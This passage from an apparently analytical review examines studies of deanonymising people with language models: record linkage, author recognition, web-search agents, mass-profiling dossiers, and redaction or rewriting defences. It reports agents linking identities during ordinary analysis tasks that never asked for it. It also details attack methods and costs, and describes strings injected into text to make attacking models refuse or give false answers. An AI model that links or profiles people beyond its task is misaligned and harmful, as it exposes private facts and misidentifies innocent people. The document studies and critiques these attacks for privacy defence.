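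The rise from 4.4 to 45.1 percent is a better measure of what the reasoning stage adds to the search. The checking model contributed to this gain both by helping to find the right candidate and by supplying the confidence score. These effects were measured separately on the divided histories. At 99 percent precision, having a model choose among the top 15 candidates raised recall by 4.3 points, and sorting the matches by plausibility to decide which to trust raised it by another 18.1. The search had put the right person first for about 60 percent of targets and among the top 15 for about 80 percent, so the later stages could not find more than about 80 percent.

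Recall at 99 percent precision is also less certain than a figure with a decimal place implies. On Hacker News, 45.1 percent of 987 targets is 445 correct matches, so at most four matches can be wrong at that precision. One more wrong match above the confidence threshold could force the attacker to raise the threshold and lose many correct matches. The paper's analysis of pool size gives a different recall, 33.0 percent, at the same precision and with the same 89,000 accounts.

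### How much overlap singles someone out

The film forums offer the most direct test of the third assumption, because the researchers could count how many films each person had discussed in both places.

| Films in both profiles | People | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

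Profiles that share more films are much easier to match, but each shared film helps less than it did in the Netflix data, where eight ratings with approximate dates singled out 99 percent of records. Netflix recorded the exact rating and date, whereas a Reddit user might mention the same film several times over some months without rating it, so the model has to estimate both. The profiles in this test also contained only film reviews. An attacker would normally have a person's other posts as well, and the higher recall on the divided histories, which drew on jobs, places and hobbies, suggests how much those can add.

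### Larger pools and targets who are not in them

A larger pool contains more people who resemble the target by chance. Lermen and colleagues measured the effect by searching for the same LinkedIn users in random subsets of the Hacker News accounts.

| Accounts in the pool | Search by embeddings | Search and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74.0% | 82.0% |
| 1,000 | 47.6% | 68.3% |
| 10,000 | 40.3% | 63.2% |
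| 89,000 | 26.6% | 55.2% |

These figures are recall at 90 percent precision. For each tenfold increase in the pool, recall falls by about 9 percentage points with reasoning and about 14 without it. Narayanan and Shmatikov's theorem has a similar form, since the number of facts it requires grows with the logarithm of the number of records. If the trend continued, the full method would find 45 percent of targets among a million accounts and 27 percent among 100 million. The last figure is little more than a guess, because it extrapolates to a pool more than a thousand times larger than any the researchers tested.

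Missing targets are a more serious difficulty. Torwid may never have joined the forum, and then every match the attacker accepts for her is false. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect on precision. Let *π* be the share of targets who are in the pool, *R* the share of those whom the attacker finds (the recall), *W* the share of them for whom the attacker names the wrong person, and *F* the share of absent targets for whom the attacker names anyone at all. Then

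precision = *πR* / (*πR* + *πW* + (1 − *π*)*F*).

An attack with *R* = 50 percent and *W* = *F* = 5 percent has a precision of 91 percent if every target is in the pool. Precision falls to 56 percent if one in eight targets is in the pool, roughly the share of Netflix's subscribers in the released file, and to 9 percent if one in 100 is.

The remedy is a threshold so strict that *F* is close to zero. Lermen and colleagues tested this by adding 5,000 Reddit users whose later halves were not in the pool. They report that their attack, without the tournament, found at least 9 percent of the matchable users at 90 percent precision, even when only one target in 10,000 had a match.

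Testing 5,000 absent users is not enough to support that claim. With one matchable target in 10,000, one false match among the 5,000 would have pushed precision below 34 percent, so the calculation must rest on a threshold at which there were none. But zero errors in 5,000 trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6 in 10,000. At that rate, an attacker who searched for 10,000 people would make about six false matches and have a 9 percent chance of finding the one person who was there, so precision would be below 2 percent. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates vary widely when matches are rare. The experiment still shows that the attack can reject most absent targets. The search alone could not do this, because the closeness of the best embedding was hardly better than chance at separating users who had a match from those who did not.

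Attacks also do worse in other tests where some targets are missing from the pool. Some services forward people's prompts to a chatbot company without their names. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether the company could match these prompts to its registered users' earlier conversations. Their attack used embeddings, with a threshold set so that it wrongly named someone for 10 percent of users outside the pool. At that threshold, it correctly identified at least one conversation for 50 to 75 percent of about 30 programmers in the pool, but for at most about 10 percent of users in a larger and more varied collection. If as many people were outside that second pool as inside it, the attack would identify about as many people wrongly as correctly.

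Pham and colleagues also tried re-ranking the matches with language models, but this brought no improvement in early experiments. The conversations in the larger collection had a median length of 45 words, whereas each half of Lermen and colleagues' Reddit histories had at least 100 comments, so the models may have had too little text to reason about.

Older methods can still be better even for ordinary records. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) describes EnsembleLink, a linkage program tested on North Carolina voters who had changed address. The task was to find them among a million voter records by name and birth year. When the true record was missing for one voter in five, two established statistical programs, fastLink and Splink, did better than EnsembleLink, though they did worse on the other benchmarks. All of these comparisons used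 cutoffs set without labelled examples.

### Whether the test accounts were too easy

People who link to their CV from a forum account may mention their employer or home town more freely than people who want to stay anonymous, and deleting their names afterwards does not remove those details. *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* concedes that such users "may not have cared about anonymity in the first place" and that its recall figures may therefore be too high. A reader raised the same objection under the researchers' blog post of the same title.

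Dividing Reddit accounts avoids that problem, since the researchers did not choose people who had revealed their names, but it introduces another. Two halves of one account are naturally alike, whereas someone who keeps a second account to discuss an illness or an affair may avoid every subject discussed in the first. The film test also left out anyone whose two profiles had no film in common. For the divided histories, the researchers kept only people who had been active for at least three years and had written at least 100 comments on each side of the gap, which excludes most casual users.

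Lermen and colleagues reply that recall may not carry over to real anonymous accounts but that the rate of false matches should. They see no reason why a well-calibrated attacker would make more wrong guesses about an average profile than about the profiles they tested, so they focus on results with very few errors. They also point out that the attack worked in several settings, each with its own bias.

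The first reply is reasonable, but even if the rate of false matches stays constant, precision falls when the attacker finds fewer people. The attack on Hacker News found 445 people and misidentified at most four. If careful users were a tenth as easy to find, the attacker would find about 45 of them and still misidentify about four, for a precision of around 92 percent. If they were a hundredth as easy to find, about half of the matches would be wrong. Precision could be even lower, because the model has more chance of choosing a stranger when the target's real account no longer stands out. A threshold that gives high precision on people who were not hiding may therefore be too lax for careful users.

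The results could also depend partly on memory, since the models had probably read much of Reddit and Hacker News during training. Lermen and colleagues answer that models did better when they reasoned for longer, which memorisation alone would not explain, and that LinkedIn profiles were probably not in the training data. Later evidence weakens the first argument. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name a text's author from memory, without a candidate pool, and longer reasoning helped there too. Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy on Reddit users it rated as only a little familiar rose from 8 percent at low effort to 38 percent at maximum effort. Lermen and colleagues also argue that memorisation would not make the threat smaller. This is true for people with long public histories, but a method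 that relied on memory would be less of a threat to someone who opened an account after the model's training ended.

### The Netflix attack repeated with language models

Ko and colleagues used the original Netflix ratings, which are exact and the kind of data the classical algorithm was designed for. They drew three random pools of 1,000 subscribers. They took two to eight ratings from each target's record, changed half of the ratings by one star on average, and moved every date by up to 21 days in either direction. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, working as agents that could read files and run code but not search the web, received only general instructions to compare films, ratings and dates. The table shows how often each method found the right subscriber.

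| Ratings known | Classical, dates within 14 days | Classical, dates within 21 days | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

GPT-5 was well ahead with two ratings, but with six or eight, a better method could gain little. The fairer comparison is with 60.2 percent, because a 14-day tolerance excludes about a third of the true dates when errors can be as large as 21 days. Claude 4.5 averaged 53.3 percent, but its results varied widely across the three pools, with a reported spread of 19 points, so the average does not show that it was worse than the algorithm. Ko and colleagues read through Claude's failures and found that it often left several candidates unresolved, while GPT-5 used small differences in dates and ratings to choose among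 them.

The measure counts correct answers but does not penalise wrong ones, so it favours a method that guesses in doubtful cases over one that declines to answer. The classical algorithm declines when the best record does not stand out.

The pools were about 480 times smaller than the Netflix release. If two noisy ratings fit one subscriber in 1,000, they will match one stranger on average in a pool of 1,000 and 480 in the full file. Narayanan and Shmatikov singled out 68 percent of records in the full file with two ratings, but they used rating dates accurate to within three days. The new result shows that an attacker no longer has to design a scoring rule or tune its settings to carry out a small attack of this kind, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 would beat the original attack at its original scale.

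### Linkage in tasks that did not ask for it

An agent that can match records may do so even when its user wants something else. Ko and colleagues tested this with InferLink, a set of invented workplace tasks. Each task includes two tables of ten people, one with identified records and one with anonymous records, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five attributes, two of them rare enough to identify that person, and each table has four others of its own.

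In one task, an online shop has a table of customers' purchases and a table of anonymous product reviews. The agent receives one of three requests about the same data: to check whether customers who write reviews spend more, to find any customer who appears in both tables, or to find the anonymous record of one particular customer. Ko and colleagues counted a link if the agent identified the right pair of records at any point in the conversation. The results table gives the average over 60 cases for each request.

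| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone who is in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular customer | 72% | 85% | 98% |

A random choice would pick the right pair 1 percent of the time, or 10 percent when the request specifies the customer, so chance does not explain the links in the first row, even for GPT-5. The type of attribute made some difference. During ordinary analysis, GPT-5 linked nobody when the tables mixed personal traits with times and places, but linked a quarter of the cases when the tables contained only times and places.

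The models seldom refused. None refused during ordinary analysis, and the highest refusal rate was 25 percent, when GPT-5 was asked to find a particular person from times and places. Ko and colleagues suspect that such requests look more like surveillance than those based on shopping habits.

The first row matters most, because the user may not realise that the analysis has identified anyone. But the benchmark's design encourages linkage, since Ko and colleagues accepted a task only if it was impossible to complete from either table alone. Matching rows was still a poor way to answer the shop's question, because it would yield only one customer with both purchases and reviews. The agent could have compared groups of customers instead.

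The design also nearly guarantees the third assumption, because each table has ten rows and the tables have two rare attributes in common. Ko and colleagues left cases with near-identical people to later work. Every pair of tables contains a true match, so the results do not measure how often an agent would link two different people if the tables had nobody in common.

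## Identifying a person without a list of candidates

Sweeney bought a voter list, Narayanan and Shmatikov had the Netflix file, and Lermen and colleagues gave their matching program 89,000 forum accounts to search. An attacker who has Agnieszka Torwid's anonymous posts but no list of possible authors must get outside facts elsewhere. A model with web access can look for pages about people who fit the posts. Without it, a model may still identify her from other writing in its training data.

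### Searching the open web

Lermen and colleagues tested whether web search could identify 338 Hacker News users whose accounts linked to their LinkedIn profiles. As in their search of the 89,000 accounts, a model summarised each user's comments and removed direct identifiers. An agent then chose its own web searches and tried to name the person described. The agent cost one to four dollars per user.

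The agent named 226 people correctly (67 percent) and 25 incorrectly, and declined to answer for 86, which leaves one user unaccounted for. Precision was 90 percent, with a margin of error from 86 to 93 percent. In two smaller groups of Reddit users, one of academics and one of people discussing their careers, recall was between 25 and 52 percent and precision between 72 and 90 percent.

Recall on Hacker News was higher than the 54 percent that the closed-pool method reached at the same precision, although here anyone on the web was a possible answer. The two tests used different sets of people and worked in opposite directions, with the closed-pool test starting from the LinkedIn profile, so the difference doesn't show that a list of candidates is a hindrance. All 338 users had a public professional profile for the agent to find, so the first assumption of record linkage held for everyone.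 Lermen and colleagues consider these users much easier to identify than most people who write under a pseudonym. They could not separate the agent's contribution from that of the search engine, whose workings are not public.

In such an attack, the agent builds the candidate pool through web searches, so the pool contains only people with a suitable web page. Barth-Jones's objection about the incomplete voter list applies here too. Suppose that Torwid's posts describe a dentist in Gdańsk who sails and has two daughters, and that four women fit this description, but only one has a web page that mentions all these details. The agent will find that woman every time, but she has only a one in four chance of being the author.

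A fact that the agent did not use in its search can help confirm a match. If the posts mention studying in Lublin, as one dentist in 20 did, and the woman on the web page also studied there, the probability that she wrote them rises from 25 to 87 percent.

### The interviews with scientists

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, after removing some identifying details. The interviewees included 125 scientists, many of whom had described their research. Three studies tried to identify the interviewees. The first was *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026).

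| Study | Interviews searched | Matches accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned specific projects | 6 | 25% |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | 27% |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 professionals | 43 | 3.4% |

The first two success rates are nearly the same, and both come from interviews that were already promising. Nine matches are 7 percent of all 125 scientists. The matches also differ in kind, because Li linked six interviews to published works rather than directly to people. A scientific paper usually has several authors, and only some of the six links pointed to a single person.

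Nobody outside Anthropic can check these names against the truth. Lermen and colleagues compared each interview with the public profile of the scientist the agent named, and rejected two of the 11 names because the interview contradicted the profile. This check can't catch a wrong name that fits, such as a colleague who worked on the same project at the same university. With only 11 names, the precision of 82 percent is also very uncertain. In the other 22 cases the agent either found nobody or refused the task, so the result does not show how many of those scientists an attacker could have found.

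### Search histories from 2006

Ko and colleagues ran a similar test on search histories that AOL released in 2006 without its users' names. They kept histories that contained more than 200 searches and gave some hint of a location, and used a model to discard those in which people had identified themselves, for instance by searching for their own names. From the rest they picked 40 in which the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests kept coming up. An agent running Google's Gemini then inferred a rough profile from each history and searched the web for a person who fitted it.

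The researchers corroborated ten of the names. In some cases, searches about a business matched an entry in a public register. In others, a combination of profession, local institutions and habits fitted only one person, or the title of a creative project appeared on a public page. Once a search history is linked to a name, its searches about illness, debt, lawsuits and family crises reveal facts about that person.

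Ko and colleagues report ten out of 40 only as a count, acknowledging that it is not a success rate. They chose the 40 because these looked identifiable, and nobody knows how many of the people behind them still have a traceable presence online. Some pages that could have confirmed a name may have disappeared since 2006, so the agent may have been right more than ten times. The count also leaves out false names, so it does not measure precision.

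As with a chatbot's answer, only details in the history that were not used to find a candidate can confirm the name.

### How much of the answer comes from search

An agent with web access may name a person correctly from what its model learned in training rather than from search. To separate the two sources, Wen and Li needed targets whose identities they knew. They took 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where users answer questions about their lives, and had a model write a fictional interview with each person using facts from their public web pages. They ran four of the attacking models with and without search.

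Without search, three models with downloadable weights still named the right person in 15 to 28 percent of the interviews. GPT-4.1 Mini, which does not reason step by step before it answers, did so in 2.8 percent.

For the agents that could search, Wen and Li checked whether the correct name appeared first in the agent's searches or in the results. If the agent searched for the name before any result had contained it, the model must have supplied the name, and the search could only corroborate it. If the name appeared first in the results, the agent probably discovered it there. Kimi K3 corroborated the name in 22.4 percent of all interviews and discovered it in 19.1 percent. When rerun without search, it still named the right person in 81 percent of the corroborated interviews, but in only 25 percent of the discovered ones. The Gemini models and the stronger setting of GPT-5.6 Terra relied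 much more on search, discovering names three to five times as often as they corroborated them.

The agents' main obstacle was finding the right page. When a search result contained the person's name, they identified that person 91 percent of the time, but even the best configuration retrieved such a result for only 53 percent of interviews. When agents had the right name in their results but failed to identify the person, they usually named someone else rather than giving no answer.

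The best agents identified about 48 percent of the people in the invented interviews, far more than the 3.4 percent of real interviews with a verified match. Part of the gap comes from the test's design, because the facts in the invented interviews came from public pages that a search could find, while a real interviewee may mention many things that no web page records. The share of real people whom the agents could have found is unknown.

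### Recognising an author from a single text

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) removed search from the attack. They gave each model one text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of names or other writing samples.

Their largest set contained 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Reviewers normally stay anonymous so that they can criticise papers freely, and the conference never published these reviews or the reviewers' names. Hal Daumé III, who had co-chaired the conference's programme and knew who the reviewers were, ran this part of the study without showing the reviews to his co-authors.

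Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 percent of the reviews, or 50 percent if the name had to match exactly. The average reviewer had written four or five of the reviews, so always naming the same person would almost never have been right. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, scored 49 percent, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model with downloadable weights, scored 5 percent.

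The reviews were never published, so Fable 5.2 can't have memorised them. It must have recognised the reviewers from their other writing or from what it had retained about their work. Some reviewers cite their own work, which makes them easier to recognise. In a separate set of 1,559 reviews from journals that publish them, Fable 5.2 correctly identified the reviewer in 80 percent of the 106 reviews that cited the reviewer's own work and in 17 percent of the others.

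Knowing who works on a subject also helps, but it does not explain most of the success. For 34 recent papers on language technology, the researchers gave Opus 5.5 five keywords and asked it to name two people who worked on the problem. It named an author of the paper in 12 percent of cases. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53 percent. When the model read the full text and had to say who wrote it, it named an author in 76 percent of cases.

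A list of candidates still makes the attack stronger. In a sample of 2,000 ICML reviews, giving Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on the conference's public list of reviewers raised its accuracy from 55 to 76 percent. Some reviewers had kept their names off the list, so the highest possible accuracy was 84 percent. Fable 5.2 therefore correctly attributed about nine in ten of the reviews written by people on the list.

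The researchers also asked Fable 5.2 for the username behind each of 1,258 recent Reddit comments, and it was right for 31 percent. Its accuracy was 69 percent for comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, 13 percent for those with between 1 and 50 posts, and 2 percent for those with none.

Reddit had already displayed the username beside each of these comments, and a username is not a legal name. The result matters more for someone who has a well-known account and opens a second one to write about something private. The attack could link the second account to the first, but an attacker would still need another source to link either account to a person. People may also write differently when they are trying to hide their identity, which this test did not measure.

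### The model as the outside source

Sweeney needed two files, a hospital file with diagnoses and a voter list with names. In author recognition, the anonymous text replaces the hospital file, and what the model retained from the author's published writing replaces the voter list. The second assumption of record linkage still holds because the published writing is separate from the anonymous text, but the attacker doesn't have to collect that writing or even know it exists.

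If this explanation is right, success should depend on how much of a person's writing the model saw in training. Developers do not publish the training data of these models, so Desai and colleagues gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 76 percent of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and for none of those by people it rated 0. It named the right Reddit account in all five attempts for 93 percent of comments by the most familiar users and for 0.4 percent of comments by unfamiliar users.

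The familiarity rating was also a better predictor of identification than how much someone posted. Among accounts with similar activity, Opus 5.5 identified 17 to 56 percent of those it rated as familiar and at most 14 percent of the rest. This is a correlation, and familiar people may be easier to recognise for other reasons, such as a distinctive specialism. Only retraining the model without someone's writing could show how much that writing contributed. Exposure to the person's writing in training is still the most plausible explanation, since the same pattern appeared in reviews, fiction and forum comments.

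People who publish the most are therefore most at risk from this attack. Fable 5.2 identified every recent story by an author whose books had more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, but only 4 percent of stories by authors without a profile there. Ruth was easy to find in the clinic's file because nobody else had her combination of attributes. Torwid's combination could be just as unusual, and she would still be nearly safe from author recognition if she had written only a few posts. She would be less safe from an agent that could search the web for her clinic.

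A prolific author also has less chance of becoming anonymous again. Deleting old posts does not remove what a model has already retained from them, and her new texts remain recognisable even under another name.

An attacker who doesn't know the right answers has to rely on the model's own confidence. On the recently published texts, Fable 5.2 reported a confidence of at least 25 percent for a quarter of its answers, and 87 percent of those were right. It gave a wrong name with a confidence of 80 percent or more in only 0.3 percent of its answers.

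But a text can have a person's recognisable style without being written by that person. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum name for each of 565 Reddit users and had it write comments in that person's style. They then asked the same model who had written the comments. Of the 166 users it had rated as familiar and had recognised from real comments, it named 74 as the author of at least one imitation. Someone could use this to make an innocent person look like the author of a forged text, and a high confidence score would make the false match more convincing.

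### From a name to hidden facts

An attacker may already know Torwid's name and want to learn what she keeps private. The attack then runs in reverse, with the name as the auxiliary information and an unknown number of scattered pages as the record. *Profiling for Pennies* started from a person's full name and main affiliation. Human experts doing the same task for comparison took about 18 minutes per person and collected about 15 facts, all correct.

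In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that investigates much more deeply and writes a dossier from sources that anyone can query online, and they tested it on consenting volunteers. In *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, Antipov (2026) reports that the agent profiled about 140 people, starting from a name and enough information to tell the person from namesakes. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. The sources included social media, public registers and commercial databases, some built from earlier data leaks.

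About 80 percent of the 89 volunteers who completed the evaluation found at least one fact they considered extremely hard to discover. The following examples combine linkage and inference in different proportions.

| Finding | What the agent linked | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two romantic relationships overlapped | Information about two partners and the same volunteer | That one relationship began before the other ended |
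| A volunteer was the child of a colonel | Father and child, who had never publicly mentioned the relationship | Possibly the relationship itself |
| A volunteer's father had disappeared | The volunteer, the father and an account of the disappearance | Little |
| A volunteer's home address | A family email domain and a village | That the domain contained the street's initials and the house number |
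| A volunteer owned an anonymous account | The account and a named person | Possibly that the same person wrote both |

Most of these findings required the agent to establish that several pages concerned the same person, and then to draw a conclusion that none of them stated. Statistics about similar people can help guess someone's income from the district where she lives, but they could not have produced the volunteer's house number, so the imputation baseline for such a finding is close to zero. The volunteer believed that the address appeared nowhere on the internet, which may well have been true.

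The two steps also fail in different ways. In one dossier, the agent made a false link when it identified a Facebook page that a family had made for its cat as the profile of the volunteer's sister. In another, it drew a false conclusion about the right person when it cast doubt on a volunteer's professional achievements.

Volunteers gave the dossiers an average of 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy, yet about 97 percent of them found at least one mistake. A detailed check of 20 dossiers found that about 3 percent of the claims were false and another 2 percent could have been either true or false. At a 3 percent error rate, a dossier with 100 claims has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one false claim if errors are independent, and a dossier with 400 claims would contain about 12. The Chinese technology outlet ifanr's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026) adds that 13 percent of the false claims assessed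 in the study could have caused serious harm.

The volunteers could recognise these errors because they knew their own lives. An employer who bought the same dossier would see a few false claims among hundreds of true ones, with nothing to show which were false. The high overall accuracy would make the false claims more believable.

### A change in ability or a change in cost

Paleka and colleagues compared the agent with three professional investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour. The agent and the investigators had to answer 88 questions about the families, relationships, homes and other personal details of seven volunteers. The investigators could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI. The table shows the results Antipov reports.

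| Who investigated | Correct answers | Average cost per investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators, for about four hours | 55% | $284 |
| Agent, with a small budget | about 55% | $16 |
| Agent, with a larger budget | 78% | $70 |

The agent matched the investigators at about an eighteenth of the cost. It did better with more money, and it answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could. But seven volunteers are a small sample, and questions about the same person are not independent tests. The investigators could not interview witnesses or visit places, as they normally would, and might have answered more questions with another four hours.

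Paleka and colleagues see the main danger as the drop in the effort needed to investigate someone, because "the average person was never worth the effort of an investigation". American law calls this kind of protection "practical obscurity", meaning that public facts can remain private in practice if they are hard to find and put together. Europe's highest court applied a similar idea in 2014, when it ordered Google to stop listing a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt. The notice was public, but a search for his name made it easy to find alongside other information about him.

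Lermen and colleagues likewise argue that a skilled investigator would recognise the clues their agent used, and that the agent mainly makes the work cheaper. The lower cost may matter little to a stalker with one target and plenty of time, but it matters far more to a government that wants to identify thousands of anonymous critics. At the prices in the comparison with investigators, 10,000 investigations would cost $2.84 million with people and $160,000 with the agent.

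The argument from cost applies better to the web searches and dossiers than to author recognition, where Desai and colleagues found what looks like a new ability. A conference reviewer might recognise a close colleague's style, but nobody has read enough to recognise thousands of reviewers across a whole field. The 15 questions that only the agent answered are harder to classify, because a longer human investigation might have answered some of them.

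The price of an automated attack also leaves out the cost of checking the results. If the agent did as well on 10,000 Hacker News users as it did on the 338, it would name about 6,700 of them correctly and 740 incorrectly, for $10,000 to $40,000. Paying an investigator $72 an hour to spend one hour checking each name would cost more than $500,000. An attacker who needs to be sure of the names would therefore save much less than the agent's price suggests. An attacker who only wants to intimidate people could skip the checking, and the errors would harm the people the agent had wrongly named.

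## Protections and the attacker knowledge they assume

A hospital that wants researchers to learn from Agnieszka Torwid's discharge letter can remove her name, have a language model rewrite the letter, or train a model on it and share only the model. A chatbot company can instruct its model not to identify anyone. Most of these protections work only against attackers who lack certain knowledge. Removing Torwid's name stops a stranger who searches the letters for it, but it may not stop a colleague who remembers that she fell ill while sailing.

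### Removing identifiers from text

Redaction programs mask names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details. A publisher who relies on one assumes that an attacker needs such a detail to find the right document. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with an attacker who instead knows three ordinary facts about the target. They took conversations with ChatGPT and patient descriptions from American medical licensing exams, and broke each text into single claims, such as "the patient smokes". The attacker received three of these claims, chosen at random and reworded. A search program picked the redacted text that matched them best, and a language model judged how much of the target's original text the attacker could learn from it.

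After Microsoft's commercial Azure tool redacted the patient descriptions, the attacker still found the right one 79 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the originals. Xin and colleagues report that 74 percent of the information remained available, only 11 points below the 85 percent measured for the unredacted descriptions.

The 74 percent figure somewhat overstates the leak. Any two patient descriptions share some claims, such as a normal temperature, and the study did not subtract what the attacker would have learned from a random patient's text. The attacker's three facts also came from the target's own text, as in most of the Netflix experiments, so these facts were always correct and the target was always in the pool.

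Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) reported much more reassuring results in *The Text Beside the Image*. They combined 13 detection programs and substituted an invented name for every name that at least one of them flagged. In 400 German cardiology letters, this method missed one of 2,800 mentions of a person, but altered about 13 percent of the words that identified nobody. In a newsletter with the same title, Maier (2026) wrote that with enough detection programs, pseudonymising clinical text (replacing its identifiers with substitutes) "has become very safe".

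The attackers in this study know names or other documents, but no facts about a patient's life. One attack compared the frequency of each invented name with a public list of real-name frequencies, and identified nobody. Another compared the words around mentions of people in different documents. In 58,636 Enron e-mails, it ranked the right person first for 72 percent of queries on the original text and 0.9 percent after the replacement. Training a program for the task raised the 0.9 percent to 3.9 percent.

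The e-mails are better evidence than the letters. Even in the original letters, the second attack found the right patient less than 3 percent of the time, because more than half of the patients appeared in only one letter and all the letters used similar wording. Maier and colleagues had also inserted the names into letters that somebody else had already de-identified, and they left the dates in place.

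The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they define failure differently. If Torwid's letter describes a dentist who had a seizure while sailing, Maier and colleagues would count the letter as protected once her name is gone. Xin and colleagues would count it as a leak if her colleague who knows about the sailing trip could find the letter and read her diagnosis. Replacing names can protect very well against an attacker who has only names but do little against one who knows the patient.

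It can also fail when the attacker's model was trained on the document. In a third test, Maier and colleagues gave a language model one marked mention of a person and ten candidate names. On original court judgments, the model picked the right name 99.5 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 11 percent when an invented name replaced the real one, close to the 10 percent expected by chance, but only to 34 percent when a neutral placeholder was used instead. The judgments are public, so the model had probably memorized some of them, and the invented names probably led it to wrong answers. But an attacker can replace the invented names with placeholders and reproduce the placeholder version exactly, so 34 percent is the better estimate of the risk.

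Web search further weakens the assumption behind redaction. Wen and Li tested protections on 143 of their 822 invented interviews. At least one model had solved each of the 143, so the results measure how much each protection helps, not how exposed a typical interviewee is. Masking names and other standard identifiers lowered the average success rate of 12 attacking configurations from 75 to 62 percent. The most successful, Kimi K3, fell only from 97 to 85 percent. The masking changed just 0.4 percent of the characters and left phrases combining a job, a project and a time period, which were enough for a search.

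Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, lowering the average to 34 percent and defeating every attacker on 44 of the 143 interviews. In other cases, models that reasoned step by step detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and still chose the right candidate, much as the Netflix algorithm could find the right record despite a few wrong ratings. False details also make the text less useful to researchers, who cannot tell which facts to trust.

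Ordinary conversations may contain less to search for. Ko and colleagues masked names, e-mail addresses and file paths in 30 ChatGPT conversations that contained private matters, then gave them all to an agent with web access. The agent named only one person, and the name was correct. Most of the other conversations contained only enough information for a rough profile. The researchers could check the name because the conversations came from a group of at most 12 people that included them.

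### Rewriting by language models

A language model can look for revealing details that a list of identifiers misses. In the usual method, which Staab and colleagues developed after their Reddit study, one model acts as the attacker and infers the writer's attributes, and another edits the passages that revealed them. If the first model infers Melbourne from a remark about a hook turn, the second might change it to "waiting at the lights". The two steps repeat until the first model can infer nothing more or the process reaches a set number of rounds. *GRASP* (2026) trains a single model to infer, to edit and to judge whether the text still reads well and keeps its meaning.

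This method assumes that the real attacker is no better than the simulated one and wants the same attributes. The original version covers eight attributes, including age, occupation and home town. On the patient descriptions, Xin and colleagues found that it left 47 percent of the information available, partly because it did not cover medical details.

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested it against agents that search the web. They used 53 of Anthropic's real interviews, which an earlier attack had linked to a person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. In their method, AURA, a model with web access first lists the details that could identify each interviewee. AURA then uses the infer-and-edit cycle to find the risky passages and rewrites only those. The table shows how many interviews three attacking models identified, and how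 much content a judging model could still recover.

| Protection | Identified, out of 53 | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking of standard identifiers | 26–40 | 96% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| Infer-and-edit cycle, eight attributes | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA, list made for each interview | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Word-by-word noise, strongest setting | 0 | 0% |
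| Word-by-word noise, weakest setting | 4–10 | 59% |

"Content kept" is the percentage of 4,758 pairings that were kept, where each pairing links a fact about the interviewee to something they said, such as a biologist saying they distrust AI summaries. The detailed instructions protected people less than the brief ones, probably because the detailed ones also specified what to preserve.

Most of AURA's advantage in privacy comes from its list of details to hide. When Li and colleagues restricted AURA to the same eight attributes and the same underlying model as the older method, attackers identified an average of 10.7 interviews, compared with 11 for the older method. Sweeney's defence also depended on the publisher knowing which attributes were dangerous. AURA draws up a new list for every text, which helps, but a better attacker may still find a clue that the list omits.

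The sample is also small, and zero identifications in 53 interviews is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5.5 percent. Experts, not the interviewees, had judged whether the original matches were right. The table also doesn't fully capture how much the rewriting distorts the text. People who compared 122 rewritten passages with the originals judged 87 percent of them faithful.

The word-by-word method in the last two rows has a very weak differential privacy guarantee. The strongest setting was *ε* = 10 for each word, which lets a single word change the odds by a factor of about 22,000. The interviews were safe at that setting because little of their text was still readable, not because of the guarantee.

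Yan and colleagues also try to disrupt the attacking model. They edit the words that contribute most to an inference, then add a string of text that makes the model refuse to answer. Together these steps reduced the accuracy of models with downloadable weights from around 50 percent to below 5 percent. The second step assumes that the attacker pastes the whole post unchanged. An attacker who deletes the string has only the edited text to overcome. For models that answer anyway, Yan and colleagues use a string that steers the model towards a false value, such as "male" for a woman. If the attribute has only two possible values, an attacker who suspects the trick can reverse the answer.

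### Refusals and privacy instructions

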